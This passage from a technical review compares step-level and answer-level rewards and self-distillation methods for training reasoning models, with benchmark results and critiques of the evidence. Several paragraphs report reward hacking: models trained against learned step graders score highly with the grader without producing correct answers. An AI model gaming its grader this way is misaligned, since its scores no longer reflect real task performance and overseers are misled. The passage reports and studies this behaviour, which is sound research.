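Training the small model Mistral-7B with the answer-trained grader still raised its GSM8K accuracy from 77.9% to 81.8%, while training it with the step-trained grader raised it to 84.1%. On MATH, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 31.3% with the answer-trained grader and 33.0% with the step-trained one. On both benchmarks, the answer-trained grader achieved just over 60% of the step-trained grader's gain. The comparison did not equalize compute, because the step labels required eight additional completions per step. The answers in those completions were also checked, so they could have provided more data for the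 answer-trained grader.

Labelling each step can take a lot of compute. In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), labelling nearly a million steps with eight completions each took about 23,040 hours on A100 chips. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the number of steps tested by using binary search. The search starts at the middle of a solution, and if no completion from there succeeds, it looks for the first mistake in the earlier half. A 16-step solution then needs about four tests instead of 16.

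The labels are also noisy. A correct step can look wrong if the model completing the solution is too weak, and a wrong step can look right if the model later corrects itself. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared how well graders found mistakes when trained on step labels from three sources. Human labels worked best, followed by labels from a language model and then labels from sampled completions, even though the human dataset was the smallest and the sampled-completion dataset the largest.

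### How success rates change along a trace

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the success rate of each prefix, called its potential, using 128 completions per prefix. They classified the potential curves of successful traces on AIME 2024 problems that the model did not always solve. A trace could fall into more than one category.

| Model | Steady improvement | Sharp rise | Sharp fall | Rise only near the end |
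|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 62% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 37% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 36% | 18% | 0% |

Bachmann and colleagues prove that the average success rate over all correct traces cannot fall as the traces get longer, but the rate can fall within an individual trace. In one geometry problem, Qwen2.5-7B set up the equations correctly and then tried a valid inequality that gave too loose a bound. The success rate dropped sharply because most completions from that point continued with the inequality. The rate recovered when the model found that two sides were equal, and rose again when it solved a cubic equation.

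A person labelling steps for correctness might approve the inequality, but its value estimated from completions would be negative. The value also depends on the model. In another problem, deriving and solving a system of equations for one variable barely raised the success rate, while substituting the result to find the second variable raised it substantially. The model could already solve the system, which looks difficult to a person, but often failed at the easy substitution that followed.

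When the chance of a correct answer rises only late in a trace, the answer is often a lucky guess. On one problem, Qwen3-0.6B generated a long stretch of reasoning that did not improve its chances, then gave the correct answer, 80, along with a statement that the reasoning did not support it. A rule extractor comparing this trace with a failed one would have the same problem as with lucky guesses on GPQA.

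### The case for rewarding only the answer

Checking a final answer is easy and rarely ambiguous when a problem has one correct number or a program must pass fixed tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used GRPO to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the required format. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it learned to write longer solutions and check its own work.

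This is strong evidence that answer-level feedback is enough for large gains. It does not show how much step rewards would have added, because the developers report no matched run with them. The feedback was easy to produce for each attempt, but the model made about 5.3 million attempts (512 in each of 10,400 training steps), hundreds of times as many as GEPA used on any one task. A method that extracts more from each trace could still be valuable where running many attempts is impractical.

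DeepSeek's developers avoided learned graders on reasoning tasks, whether trained on steps or answers, because models tend to find ways to score well without solving the problem (reward hacking). They had tried step graders early in the project but, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), dropped them partly because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether one was correct. They did use learned graders for open-ended tasks such as writing, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because they had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

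*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) shows that replacing the answer check with a step grader can sharply reduce accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to maximize the product of its step scores reached 31.2% on GSM8K and 14.2% on MATH, compared with 71.1% and 39.8% under ordinary GRPO. But a 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way lost less than a point on either benchmark.

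Scoring the solutions with a second grader helps to confirm the cause. On a set of hard problems, solutions from the model trained on step scores averaged 0.51 with the grader used in training but 0.03 with the second one. Solutions from a model trained with the more cautious VeriGate method averaged 0.20 with the training grader and 0.14 with the second. Both models got under 2% of the answers right, so the first model's higher score with the training grader did not come with more correct answers.

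Step scores can also be nearly unrelated to success without any such exploitation. In *SWE-Shepherd* (2026), which graded the steps of programming agents, the average step reward was 0.489 on solved tasks and 0.482 on unsolved ones. Rewarding the content of a trace may also teach a model to write what the grader scores highly, making its traces less informative about how it reached its answers.

### Step rewards already present in GRPO

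Final answers alone may provide some of the information in step rewards. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO with answer-level rewards is equivalent to training with a particular kind of step reward. When several attempts begin with the same tokens, the reward for that shared opening is their average final reward, which is a prefix success rate computed from attempts already in the group.

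In the Thunderbird example, five of eight attempts succeeded. Suppose four of the eight shared an opening and three of those four succeeded. The opening then gets an advantage of +0.77 three times and −1.29 once, which averages +0.26. Treating the opening as a step with a reward of 0.75 gives the same result, (0.75 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ +0.26. The proof assumes one update per batch of attempts and a version of GRPO that gives every token equal weight.

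Sullivan and Koller found that at least two attempts shared an opening in 99.8% of groups of six. This is a poor measure of how useful the hidden step reward is, because a group counts even if two attempts share only their first token. The share of each trace that overlapped with another is more relevant, and it grew considerably during training. But once an attempt no longer matches any other, all its remaining tokens receive the same reward, so GRPO cannot locate a mistake after that point within the group.

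The equivalence also shows that if the best attempt in a group shares its opening with two failures, GRPO may make that opening less likely, and that the effect is multiplied by the number of attempts that share it. Sullivan and Koller divided the weight of each shared token by that number. With one small model, this raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 48.4% to 55.8% in one setting and from 53.9% to 57.4% in another. With a second model, the average rose from 8.4% to 10.0% in one setting and fell slightly in the other. The tests were small, with a standard error of about nine points on AIME for the first model, but the results suggest that better use of answer-level rewards can produce gains like those claimed for step graders.

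*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another method, PRIME, which trains a grader on final outcomes and uses it to derive a reward for each step, without separate step labels.

### When every attempt gets the same reward

Step graders can add the most when all attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, because GRPO gets no training signal from such groups. On hard problems, all attempts often fail. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts will all fail about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). In VeriGate's experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had no successful attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and 39.9% after one pass through the data. On a harder collection, the share fell from 82.9% to 78.2%.

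Several methods from 2026 therefore add step rewards to the outcome reward instead of replacing it. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026), the outcome reward cancels when attempts have the same result, and differences in their verified steps determine which ones training favours. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) similarly uses differences in reasoning quality when every attempt in a group succeeds. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) also scores each action by an agent that operates software. The score is high only if the agent carried out the action correctly and the surrounding group of actions contributed to the task.

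VeriGate restricts step grading further, using it only when every attempt in a group fails. In that case, it credits each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, measured against the average for that problem. When a group contains both successes and failures, it uses ordinary GRPO. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, VeriGate averaged 27.8% accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 24.8% for GRPO. Using the step grader on every problem reduced accuracy to 21.7%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate averaged 43.6% and GRPO 42.0%.

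The paper reports an average improvement of about 20% for the smaller model, but this figure averages relative gains, which gives great weight to benchmarks with low scores. Most of the three-point average gain comes from one competition benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Dr. GRPO, an improved version of GRPO that also uses only answers, averaged 26.6%. On the five benchmarks other than AMC, Dr. GRPO scored slightly higher than VeriGate, at 28.8% compared with 27.8%. VeriGate's advantage over a good answer-only method is uncertain because the paper reports only one score per method and benchmark.

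Another ablation in the paper kept the rule about when to use the grader but combined its step scores into one score per attempt. This version averaged 26.7%, which preserves about 60% of VeriGate's gain over GRPO. Every final answer in these groups was wrong, so the answer check could not rank the attempts, and the grader's ranking had to come from the solutions themselves. If the gain is real, much of it seems to come from ranking failed attempts by quality, even without locating the mistake in each.

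## Self-distillation: a successful attempt used to correct a failed one

Self-distillation can give feedback on each token without human step labels or extra completions, because the model re-scores its own failed attempt with a successful one in its context. Ordinary distillation trains a student model to imitate the predictions of a stronger teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that also receives privileged context, which is text the student does not see, such as a correct solution.

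Hübotter and colleagues call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Its privileged context can be a successful attempt by the same model at the same input. SDPO therefore uses the same kind of pair as ContraPrompt, but it changes the model's weights and doesn't describe the difference between the attempts in words.

### How the self-teacher re-scores an attempt

SDPO repeats four steps during training:

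1. The student makes a group of attempts at one problem, and a checker scores each one.
2. For each failed attempt, the program writes a prompt for the self-teacher. It contains the problem, a successful attempt from the group and an instruction to solve the problem correctly.
3. The program places the failed attempt after this prompt, as if the self-teacher were writing it, and records the probability that the self-teacher gives each possible next token at each position. The self-teacher generates no new text, so this step is cheap.
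4. Training moves the student's probabilities, computed without the successful attempt, toward the self-teacher's.

The advantage of a token is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

A = log(teacher probability / student probability).

Suppose a problem asks for a distance in kilometres. The successful attempt converts 60 miles to 97 kilometres, while the failed one gives "The distance is 60 kilometres". After "The distance is 60", the student gives "kilometres" a probability of 0.6 and the self-teacher gives it 0.1, so its advantage is A = log(0.1 / 0.6) ≈ −1.8. If the student gives "miles" 0.2 and the self-teacher gives it 0.7, "miles" has an advantage of about +1.25 even though it doesn't appear in the failed attempt, whereas GRPO can only favour words that the student wrote.

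The training loss at each position is the average of log(student probability / teacher probability), weighted by the student's probabilities. If the two agree on all other words, the loss here is 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.2 × 1.25 ≈ 0.82. It is zero wherever they agree completely. (In practice, Hübotter and colleagues use a symmetric relative of this loss, which makes training more stable.)

A correct step can get a negative advantage if the self-teacher gives it a low probability because the successful attempt used different words. The self-teacher is also conditioned on the failed attempt up to each position, so it may not penalize later steps that follow logically from an early error.

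If the attempt itself succeeded, the program shows it to the self-teacher as the correct solution, so SDPO can learn from groups in which every attempt succeeds. If every attempt fails and the checker returns only a score, the self-teacher has no extra information, so SDPO learns nothing.

The self-teacher needs to change slowly or not at all. On programming problems, the best accuracy during training was 36.1% when the self-teacher was always the latest copy of the student, 48.8% when it stayed fixed at the original weights, and 49.3% to 50.6% when it was updated slowly toward the student. Most of the gain is therefore possible with a fixed self-teacher, which differs from the original model only in its input.

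### Results with and without written feedback

Hübotter and colleagues first tested SDPO with only right-or-wrong rewards. They trained two models on undergraduate science questions and on choosing the correct call to a software tool. The percentages below are each method's best test accuracy within five hours of training.

| Task | GRPO, Qwen3-8B | SDPO, Qwen3-8B | GRPO, Olmo3-7B | SDPO, Olmo3-7B |
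|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

The paper reports an aggregate accuracy of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO, although the ten pairs in the table average 70.0% and 66.8%. SDPO scored lower than GRPO on biology with both models and on tool use with Olmo. Chemistry with Olmo accounts for most of SDPO's lead. Without that result, the averages are 68.9% and 67.9%.

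SDPO's responses were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average, which Hübotter and colleagues interpret as more efficient reasoning. Their example is a multiple-choice question about how a molecule divides between octanol and water. The GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, much of it repetition, and chose the wrong option. The SDPO model wrote 764 tokens and chose the right one, reasoning that such molecules typically have values between 2.0 and 3.0 and that 2.61 was a reasonable estimate. The short response contains little calculation, so another possible explanation is that the model learned which answers tend to be right.

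The programming tests used 131 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. Here the self-teacher could also read the output of a failed program, such as an error message and the input that caused it. Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

The model appears to have trained on the same 131 problems it was scored on, with half of each problem's tests visible during training and all of them used for the final score. If so, the result shows faster learning on those problems but is weaker evidence about new ones.

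*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept training and test problems separate and reports less favourable results for SDPO. Averaged over programming, mathematics and science, Qwen3-8B scored 60.1% with SDPO and 63.1% with GRPO, while Olmo scored 57.7% with SDPO and 60.4% with GRPO. On mathematics, SDPO left both models less accurate than they were before training. On programming, it was about equal to GRPO with Qwen and 2.5 points better with Olmo. The training run was smaller and updated only a small set of added weights, and all the methods used the same learning rate, which may not have suited SDPO. Still, SDPO's advantage over GRPO seems to depend heavily on the task and the training setup.

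How much SDPO helps also depends on the model. In Hübotter and colleagues' programming tests, its lead was small with the smallest Qwen3 model and grew with model size. With the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. A weak model may not be able to use a successful attempt to judge a failed one.

### Two ablations, and what neither removes

SDPO differs from GRPO both in the text available to the self-teacher and in how finely it assigns credit. To separate these two effects, Hübotter and colleagues compared three versions of SDPO on the programming problems. The logit-level version computes advantages for the 100 most likely next tokens at each position, and the token-level version does so for only one token at each position. The sequence-level version averages the advantages over the whole attempt, so every token gets the same value, as in GRPO.

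Assigning credit at a finer level worked better, with the logit-level version performing best and the sequence-level version worst. But even the sequence-level version clearly beat GRPO, so the richer feedback helped even without locating the mistake. Part of that benefit may come from groups where every attempt gets the same reward, because the sequence-level version can still rank those attempts, which GRPO cannot do.

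The other ablation varied the privileged context. "Own solution" means a successful attempt from the same group. Accuracies are averages over three training runs.

| What the self-teacher reads | Self-teacher before training (%) | Student after training (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Program output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| Own solution | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Program output and own solution | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

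Using both program output and successful attempts worked best, possibly because together they cover more problems. According to the paper's prompt template, the self-teacher gets program output only when the group contains no successful attempt. If the ablation followed that rule, no prompt contained both kinds of feedback, and the 5.7 points gained by adding output come from problems the student had not yet solved.

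Quoting the failed attempt in the self-teacher's prompt lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. When the self-teacher wrote its own solutions from this prompt, 30% of them produced the same program output as the failed attempt, compared with 10% when the prompt did not quote it. SDPO still uses the failed attempt in every condition, because it is the text that the self-teacher re-scores. The ablation tests only whether to show it a second time.

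Neither ablation separates the reasoning in the successful attempt from its answer. The finer-credit versions all use the same privileged context, and the "own solution" condition includes the whole attempt. On a multiple-choice question, the self-teacher could lower the probability of a wrong option simply because the right one is in its context. In programming, reasoning and answer are harder to distinguish because the final answer is a complete working program.

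For failed attempts at logic puzzles, *H²SD* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a self-teacher that read only the final answer with one that read a successful attempt from the same group. Using the successful attempt instead of the answer alone raised accuracy on Sudoku from 20.9% to 46.4% and on a maze puzzle from 16.4% to 19.6%. On Calcudoku, a grid puzzle with arithmetic constraints, it lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 22.7%, below the model's 35.2% before training. So training with a successful trace can work much better or much worse than training with the answer alone, though each condition was trained only once.

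### Contexts that preceded a correct answer

Chen and colleagues developed LEAF, in which the model makes 20 attempts at each training problem, one after another, before it trains. For most attempts, the model is given a context containing the end of the previous attempt, a verdict on it and any test output. Every fifth attempt starts afresh so that the model doesn't stay on a bad line of reasoning. LEAF saves each context that led to a correct answer. During training, the self-teacher reads one of these contexts and re-scores a new attempt by the student.

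Chen and colleagues tested which contexts make a good teacher by measuring how accurately the self-teacher answered the training problems with each one. In the mismatched condition, they kept a successful context but replaced its feedback with feedback from another attempt or problem.

| Context given to the self-teacher | Qwen3-8B (%) | Olmo-3-7B (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Led to a correct answer | 85.7 | 78.4 |
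| Led to a correct answer, mismatched feedback | 79.3 | 76.6 |
| Led to a wrong answer | 55.7 | 58.1 |

A "successful" trace is one after which the model answered correctly, even if the trace itself was wrong. The model keeps making attempts after it solves a problem, so some contexts with successful traces already contain the solution and a verdict that it is right. Successful traces also come more often from easy problems. Both would produce a large gap between the top and bottom rows even if the reasoning in the traces made no difference.

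The mismatched condition is better controlled because it keeps the previous attempt the same. The largest drop was 13.7 points, for Qwen on programming problems, where the feedback includes the failed tests. In mathematics and science the feedback is only a verdict, so a mismatch changes very little. Specific feedback evidently helps the self-teacher answer, but most of the useful information seems to come from the previous attempt.

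All of these figures are for the self-teacher, and Chen and colleagues did not train a student with the worse contexts. A student's results may not follow its self-teacher's. In SDPO's ablation, adding program output to successful attempts left the self-teacher's initial accuracy almost unchanged (42.4% and 42.5%) but raised the student's final accuracy by 5.7 points.

The full LEAF method produced better students than GRPO, by 1.6 points with Qwen and 2.6 with Olmo. Its largest gain with Qwen was on mathematics, where accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 86.5% for GRPO. LEAF's students also wrote responses 1.6 times as long as the original models did, and across the methods Chen and colleagues tested, longer responses were associated with larger gains. Some of LEAF's improvement may therefore come from teaching the student to reason for longer, which would depend little on what any particular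 trace contained.

### Critiques that follow the student's own steps

A successful attempt may take a different route from the failed one, which makes it hard for the self-teacher to distinguish mistakes from harmless differences. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested whether feedback works better when it follows the student's own steps. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 difficult mathematics problems. In one condition, the self-teacher received a reference solution. In another, it received a critique written by a larger model, QwQ-32B. The critique copied the student's correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step and completed the solution in the student's notation.

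On 30 test problems with 12 attempts each, self-distillation got 129 of 360 attempts right (35.8%) with the aligned critique and 110 (30.6%) with the reference solution, while GRPO got 71 (19.7%). Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample is smaller than 360. Kara and Ersoy also picked the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) for each method by its score on these same test problems. Both kinds of self-distillation beat GRPO by a large margin, but the 19-attempt gap between the critique and the reference solution is uncertain.

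Their token-by-token analysis is more informative. When the student had solved a problem correctly, a self-teacher given the reference solution assigned negative advantages to tokens throughout the attempt, apparently because the reference used different steps and wording. A self-teacher given the aligned critique assigned positive advantages throughout. When the attempt contained an error, the critique produced a sharp negative shift just after the wrong step, while the reference solution again lowered the advantages of nearly all tokens.

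How much the critique copied made a large difference:

- If it only stated that a step was correct, without repeating the step, the advantages on correct work turned negative.
- If it quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the advantages were mostly positive, even on the error.
- If it quoted the work up to the error and then wrote the correct step, it supported the sound steps and penalized the error.

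Kara and Ersoy suggest that the self-teacher is copying. Language models tend to repeat passages already in their context, so quoting a step makes it more probable whether or not it is right. Copying would also explain why SDPO did worse with the failed attempt in the prompt. Many of the self-teacher's positive advantages may therefore reflect only which words are in its context, which complicates the idea that it evaluates reasoning.

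The comparison does not fully isolate alignment. The critic saw the reference solution and wrote a full corrected solution for each attempt. The self-teacher in that condition therefore also benefited from the work of a second, much larger model. A useful control would have the critic rewrite the reference solution in the student's style without reading the student's attempt.

### Showing the search queries but not the answer

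*Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026) provides the clearest test of what to remove from a successful trace. It alternated GRPO with self-distillation to train a model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. After each round of GRPO, the model made five attempts at each question, and the program selected the successful attempt with the fewest searches. The self-teacher received only the queries from that attempt, in order, without the reasoning, the retrieved passages or the answer.

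One question is when the father of Alexander of Masovia died. In an early attempt, the model found the father's name, Siemowit IV, but then searched for Alexander's own death and answered with that date. In a successful attempt, it searched first for Alexander's father and then for the death of Siemowit IV. These queries contain a plan and an intermediate result, the father's name, but not the final answer.

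Liang and colleagues tried several versions of the privileged context with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They scored each version by the average share of exactly correct answers on seven sets of questions.

| What the self-teacher reads | Score | Searches per attempt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Queries in order | 0.440 | 2.12 |
| Queries in shuffled order | 0.431 | 2.09 |
| Queries and retrieved passages | 0.428 | 1.74 |
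| Queries and final answer | 0.425 | 1.91 |
| Full trajectory | 0.420 | 1.38 |
| Nothing extra (GRPO only) | 0.426 | 2.05 |

When the self-teacher was given the full successful trajectory, the student scored 0.420, slightly below the 0.426 it reached without distillation. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the trajectory revealing the answer. The self-teacher then doesn't need to search, so it gives further queries a low probability, and the student learns to answer before it has enough evidence. Searches per attempt fell from 2.05 to 1.38, which supports this explanation.

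Over three training runs, the standard deviation was 0.006 with the ordered queries and 0.007 without distillation. The full trajectory scored 0.006 below GRPO, so that difference is no larger than ordinary variation. It scored 0.020 below the queries alone, which is more than twice the variation expected between two single runs. The effect of shuffling the queries is too small to be sure of, although Liang and colleagues found a larger loss on questions that need several dependent searches.

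This is some of the best evidence that intermediate steps can help without the final answer, but two controls reduce the gain that the queries can explain. First, the score fell to 0.420 when the reference was a random attempt, right or wrong, so the queries had to come from a successful attempt. Second, ordinary GRPO with a small bonus for correct attempts that used fewer searches reached 0.433, while the longest GRPO run without the bonus peaked at 0.427. The bonus therefore achieved nearly half of the improvement using only the outcome and the number of searches. The remaining 0.007 is close to the variation between runs.

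The experiment also provides little evidence about written reasoning, because the full trajectory added the reasoning, passages and answer together. No condition showed the self-teacher only the queries and reasoning.

In all three systems where researchers tried it, training the student to imitate successful text worked less well than having a self-teacher re-score the student's own attempts. Imitation reached 0.428 in Search-E1, 42.7% in SDPO's programming test (against 48.8% for re-scoring), and about 58% with both models in LEAF (against 64.7% and 63.0%). The value of a successful trace depends on how training uses it, so a poor result from imitation is weak evidence that the trace contains no useful signal.

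### Pitfalls from groups with no success

SDPO needs either a successful attempt or some written feedback. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, SRD, that can also use groups in which every attempt failed. The student reads only the task and writes a prediction of the pitfalls it may meet. The self-teacher, which has also read a completed failed attempt, re-scores that prediction token by token, rather than the failed attempt itself. Training moves the student's prediction toward the self-teacher's, alongside ordinary GRPO. The student doesn't need to write these predictions at test time.

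When a model with 2 billion parameters trained on programming problems, every attempt failed in 98% of its groups, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from. With GRPO, its success rate on the training problems never rose above 1.6% and ended at 0.0%. With SRD and the same number of attempts, the rate reached 60.6%.

Not all of this can be credited to the failed traces, because the self-teacher's context also includes the correct solution or answer and, where available, a note on the error. Its predictions could therefore pass on information about how to solve the problem. The failed attempts may also have mattered mainly at the start, since GRPO can take over once some attempts succeed. Running SRD with the correct solution but without the failed attempt would show how much the failures added.

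A fairer baseline is a self-distillation method that already gives its self-teacher a verified solution. Adding the pitfall predictions to this method raised accuracy on the 2026 AIME by 3.3 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.7 points for a 9-billion-parameter one. The evaluation used 30 problems with eight attempts at each, so the gains amount to eight and four more correct attempts out of 240.

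Zhang and colleagues also had the student predict the knowledge it would need, with a self-teacher that was given successful attempts. On mathematics, adding these predictions to the predicted pitfalls brought at most a small gain and sometimes lowered accuracy below the level without SRD. On simulated household tasks, adding them raised success from 71.0% to 75.4% with GRPO but lowered it from 68.5% to 55.9% with another training method.

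## Answer, full solution or unrelated solution: controls on self-distillation

A self-teacher that reads a whole successful attempt receives the reasoning and the final answer together, and SDPO's ablations do not separate the two. Several groups have since varied the privileged context more directly, giving the self-teacher only the answer, a solution to a different problem, or nothing beyond the problem itself, and then comparing the resulting students. Most of this work uses competition mathematics and on-policy self-distillation, in which the self-teacher usually keeps the model's original weights and reads a worked solution from a dataset.

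### More reasoning in the context, slightly higher scores

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning*, varied how much reasoning the self-teacher sees. Their student was Qwen3-4B, and a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions. As in GRPO, the student makes eight attempts at each problem and a checker marks the answers. The self-teacher then re-scores the failed attempts, and its probabilities affect only how strongly training penalizes each token in them. The weight on a token's penalty is

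w = (1 − λ) + λ × clip(student probability / teacher probability),

where the clip function keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, and λ falls from 0.5 to 0 over the course of training. Successful attempts keep their ordinary GRPO advantage.

| What the self-teacher reads | Average score (%) | Correct attempts out of 360 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 59.2 | 213 |
| No self-teacher (GRPO) | 60.6 | 218 |
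| Final answer | 61.7 | 222 |
| Hint of up to three sentences, and the answer | 61.7 | 222 |
| Outline of up to eight steps, and the answer | 62.5 | 225 |
| Full trace | 63.9 | 230 |

Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that more complete reasoning produces stronger gains. The order of the results supports this, since five trained versions with two tied would fall into that order by chance only about one time in 60. The size of the effect is much less certain. The test had 90 problems with four attempts at each, so the 2.2-point gap between the answer version and the full-trace version is eight attempts. The full-trace version got seven more attempts right on AIME 2024, one fewer on a second benchmark and two more on a third. Sampling error in the test attempts could be as large as 3.6 points. They report no repeated training runs, and the four random seeds they list were for drawing the test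 attempts.

Two other versions in the same ablation suggest that the scores are sensitive to the training setup. When the full trace also changed the weights on successful attempts, the student scored 61.4%, slightly below the answer-only version. When the trace provided the whole training signal, without a checker, the student scored 63.3% after 25 updates, 59.7% after 50 and 55.8% after 150. The ablation uses the score after 50 updates, which is 3.6 points lower than the score after 25. That difference is larger than the gap between the answer and the full trace.

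The formula also limits how much the solution can affect training. The weight starts between 0.9 and 1.1 and the range narrows from there, so the self-teacher can change a token's penalty by at most 10%. A 3.3-point advantage over GRPO would be surprisingly large for such a small adjustment.

Chen, Liu and colleagues repeated the main experiment with solutions from two other models, a second open model and GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna returned only short final write-ups, which averaged 247 tokens, while the traces from Qwen3-32B and the second open model averaged about 4,000. Students did about as well with the write-ups as with the traces. Averaged over four students, the scores were 40.5% with traces from Qwen3-32B, 40.3% with those from the second open model and 40.2% with Luna's write-ups. Luna is much better at these problems (87.2% on the test set, against 69.2% for Qwen3-32B), so its solutions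 may have been correct more often, which could compensate for the missing reasoning.

All of these solutions came from stronger models, so even a well-replicated advantage for the full trace would combine the benefit of seeing the steps with the benefit of knowledge that the student's own successful attempts might lack.

The paper's best evidence for the content of the trace is a single example. In one failed attempt, the student calculates 1/5^m − 1/5^(m+1) and writes 1/5^(m+1) instead of 4/5^(m+1). With the full trace in its context, the self-teacher gives the wrong numerator a much lower probability than the student does. With only the final answer, 14, the two probabilities are almost the same. Only the trace indicates which line is wrong. However, the example doesn't show whether the student learns from the self-teacher's lower probability.

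### What a model can do with a solution in front of it

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested the self-teacher and the student separately, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each model, they took 50 attempts in which two judge models had found a mathematical error, and they cut off each attempt just after the error. The model then continued each attempt four times in each of three conditions.

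| What the model reads | 1.7B recovered (%) | 4B recovered (%) | 8B recovered (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Problem only | 48.5 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Solution to another problem | 41.5 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| Correct solution | 74.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 |

The correct solution raised recovery by 22.5 to 26 points, while a solution to another problem lowered it by 7 to 15. The gain therefore came from the content of the solution rather than from extra mathematical text alone.

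On problems that a model had failed all 12 times, the effect was even larger. The 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 1.1% of new attempts without the solution and 64.2% with it. Some of this improvement came from copying. A judge compared pairs of wrong and right responses to these problems without knowing which condition had produced them. It found that a third of the improved responses closely followed the supplied solution, and that fewer than half justified their reasoning independently.

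Self-distillation instead requires the self-teacher to lower the probability of the student's text where the student goes wrong. Qiu and Agarwal therefore asked each model whether a partial attempt contained an error. With the correct solution available, the models flagged 25.5%, 13.0% and 16.5% of the erroneous attempts, in order of model size. Without it, they flagged 23.0%, 14.5% and 18.5%. These rates are somewhat too low because responses in the wrong format, between 3% and 21% of the total, counted as misses. But format problems were about equally common with and without the solution, so they do not explain why the solution failed to help.

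A model's token probabilities might reflect an error that its stated verdict misses. Two further tests make this less likely as a general explanation. In most settings, the gap between the self-teacher's probabilities and the student's was about as large on correct attempts as on incorrect ones. Qiu and Agarwal also had the student write four short continuations from a point just before an error, then selected one by how much more probable it was under the self-teacher than under the student. Compared with selecting by the student's own probabilities, this raised the success rate by 5.7 points for the smallest model. The changes for the other two models, +0.7 and −1.2 points, were indistinguishable from no effect.

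So a model can use a solution to finish a problem without recognizing what was wrong with the attempt it was given. This fits Kara and Ersoy's finding that a self-teacher given a reference solution lowered the probability of nearly all the student's tokens, including the correct ones.

### Students whose teachers saw only the problem

The most direct test of transfer is to train two students identically, except that one student's self-teacher reads the solution and the other's reads only the problem. But if the self-teacher that reads only the problem has the same weights and settings as its student, it makes exactly the same predictions, and training changes nothing.

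Qiu and Agarwal avoided this by using Qwen3's thinking mode, which makes the model write a long block of reasoning before its response. In their main comparison, thinking mode was on for the self-teacher and off for the student. They trained each student on 3,200 problems, repeated each condition three times, and tested the students on five competitions with thinking mode off and on.

| Model and test mode | Before training (%) | Teacher saw solution (%) | Teacher saw problem only (%) | Problem-only advantage, with 95% interval |
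|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.7B, thinking off | 8.7 | 8.5 | 9.9 | +1.36 (−0.33 to 2.93) |
| 4B, thinking off | 16.1 | 28.7 | 43.9 | +15.21 (10.88 to 22.82) |
| 8B, thinking off | 18.3 | 36.1 | 44.7 | +8.60 (0.90 to 13.30) |
| 1.7B, thinking on | 36.3 | 41.6 | 39.0 | −2.59 (−3.54 to −1.19) |
| 4B, thinking on | 60.4 | 60.3 | 61.0 | +0.71 (−0.26 to 1.38) |
| 8B, thinking on | 62.5 | 64.6 | 64.5 | −0.09 (−0.62 to 0.72) |

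Each condition had only three training runs, so the intervals show how much the runs varied and are not reliable confidence intervals. Even so, the advantage at 4B with thinking mode off is too large and consistent to dismiss.

Accuracy without thinking mode nearly doubled at both 4B and 8B for students whose teachers saw a solution, but students whose teachers never saw one improved more. The solution was therefore not necessary for the gain and apparently reduced it. Qiu and Agarwal call this pattern reasoning arbitrage. The self-teacher can already reason at length in thinking mode, and training makes the student do more of this when thinking mode is off. Even the best 4B student remained well below the 60.4% that the untrained model reached with thinking mode on.

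With thinking mode on, the solution-informed teacher produced the better student by 2.6 points at 1.7B, but the two kinds of student were about equal at 4B and 8B. The 1.7B result is the best evidence in this comparison that the solution added something.

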